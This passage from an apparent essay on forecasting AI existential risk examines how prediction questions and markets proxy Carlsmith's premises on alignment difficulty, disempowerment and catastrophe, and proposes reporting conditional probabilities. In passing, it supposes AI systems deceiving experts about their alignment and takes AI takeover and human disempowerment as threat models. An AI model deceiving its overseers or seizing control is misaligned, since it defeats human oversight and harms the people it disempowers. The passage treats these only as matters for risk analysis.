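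The proxy for Alignment Difficulty, taken from one of the conditional trees, is weak. If AGI had a 35 percent chance of not arriving by 2070, the forecast would be at least 35 percent before the forecaster had considered alignment. The question also relies partly on whether experts believe a system is aligned, so a system that deceived them could cause it to resolve incorrectly. Finally, the question doesn't compare the difficulty of building aligned and misaligned systems, which is what the premise is about.

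Bets on disempowerment also have a practical problem. Nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction, so traders have a reason to bet against it whatever they believe. Yudkowsky's question on Manifold closes years before its 2030 deadline and the bets are cancelled, but traders can keep profits from earlier price changes. It stood at 13 percent when a similar question without these rules stood at 5 percent. The different incentives may explain part of the gap, but traders on his question profit by predicting other traders' opinions rather than extinction.

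A pessimist could instead take $100 now and promise to repay more if people are still in control in 2070. Ignoring interest, a fair repayment would be about $105 if disempowerment has a 5 percent chance and $101 if it has a 1 percent chance. Over more than four decades, small changes in interest rates would change the fair repayment by far more than that $4 difference.

Even if people survive, they can't observe that a loss of power is permanent. Nor could any judge confirm the million-year collapse in the institute's project with skeptical and concerned participants. A reader of the results thought the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover, since AI systems might keep some people alive and run a booming economy. If he gave all such catastrophes a 40 percent chance, he would answer 10 percent to the institute's question.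 He suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill people if they tried. That is closer to Carlsmith's meaning, but a judge would have to assess a power the systems may never use.

The Catastrophe premise depends partly on values, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition of an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks highly intelligent systems will converge on good goals, or that the systems' own happiness would make up for our loss of power, might deny that a future without human control is a catastrophe. Carlsmith also notes that if an existential catastrophe is defined as a large fall in the future's expected value, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as one. A panel of philosophers could vote on what counts as a catastrophe, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's views.

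### When a question and a premise come apart

If two people answer the same precise question, their forecasts at least refer to the same event. The cost is that the answer may no longer represent what they believe about the premise. Forecasters could reduce this cost by also stating how likely they think the premises are to be true after a yes and after a no:

P(premises) = P(yes) × P(premises | yes) + P(no) × P(premises | no)

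In the earlier example, the strict draft has a 10 percent chance of yes. The first four premises are true in 8 of those 10 percentage points (80 percent) and in 6 of the other 90 (about 7 percent). The broad draft has a 22 percent chance of yes, and the same premises are true in 13 of those 22 points (59 percent) and in 1 of the other 78 (about 1 percent). With either draft, the total probability that the four premises are true is 14 percent, so readers can see that the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

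By these figures, a yes on the strict draft would be stronger evidence that the premises are true than a yes on the broad draft, but a no on the strict draft would be weaker evidence that at least one premise is false. A government would therefore prefer the strict draft if it wanted few false alarms, and the broad one if it was more afraid of missing a real danger.

No judge can check the added conditional probabilities, which depend on how each person reads the premises. The method shows this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. It is most useful for High-Impact Failures, where the damage can be measured and only its cause remains in doubt. For Disempowerment, forecasters would have to rely on partial or early signs of lost control, and most of their probability would still depend on judgments that nobody can settle in time.
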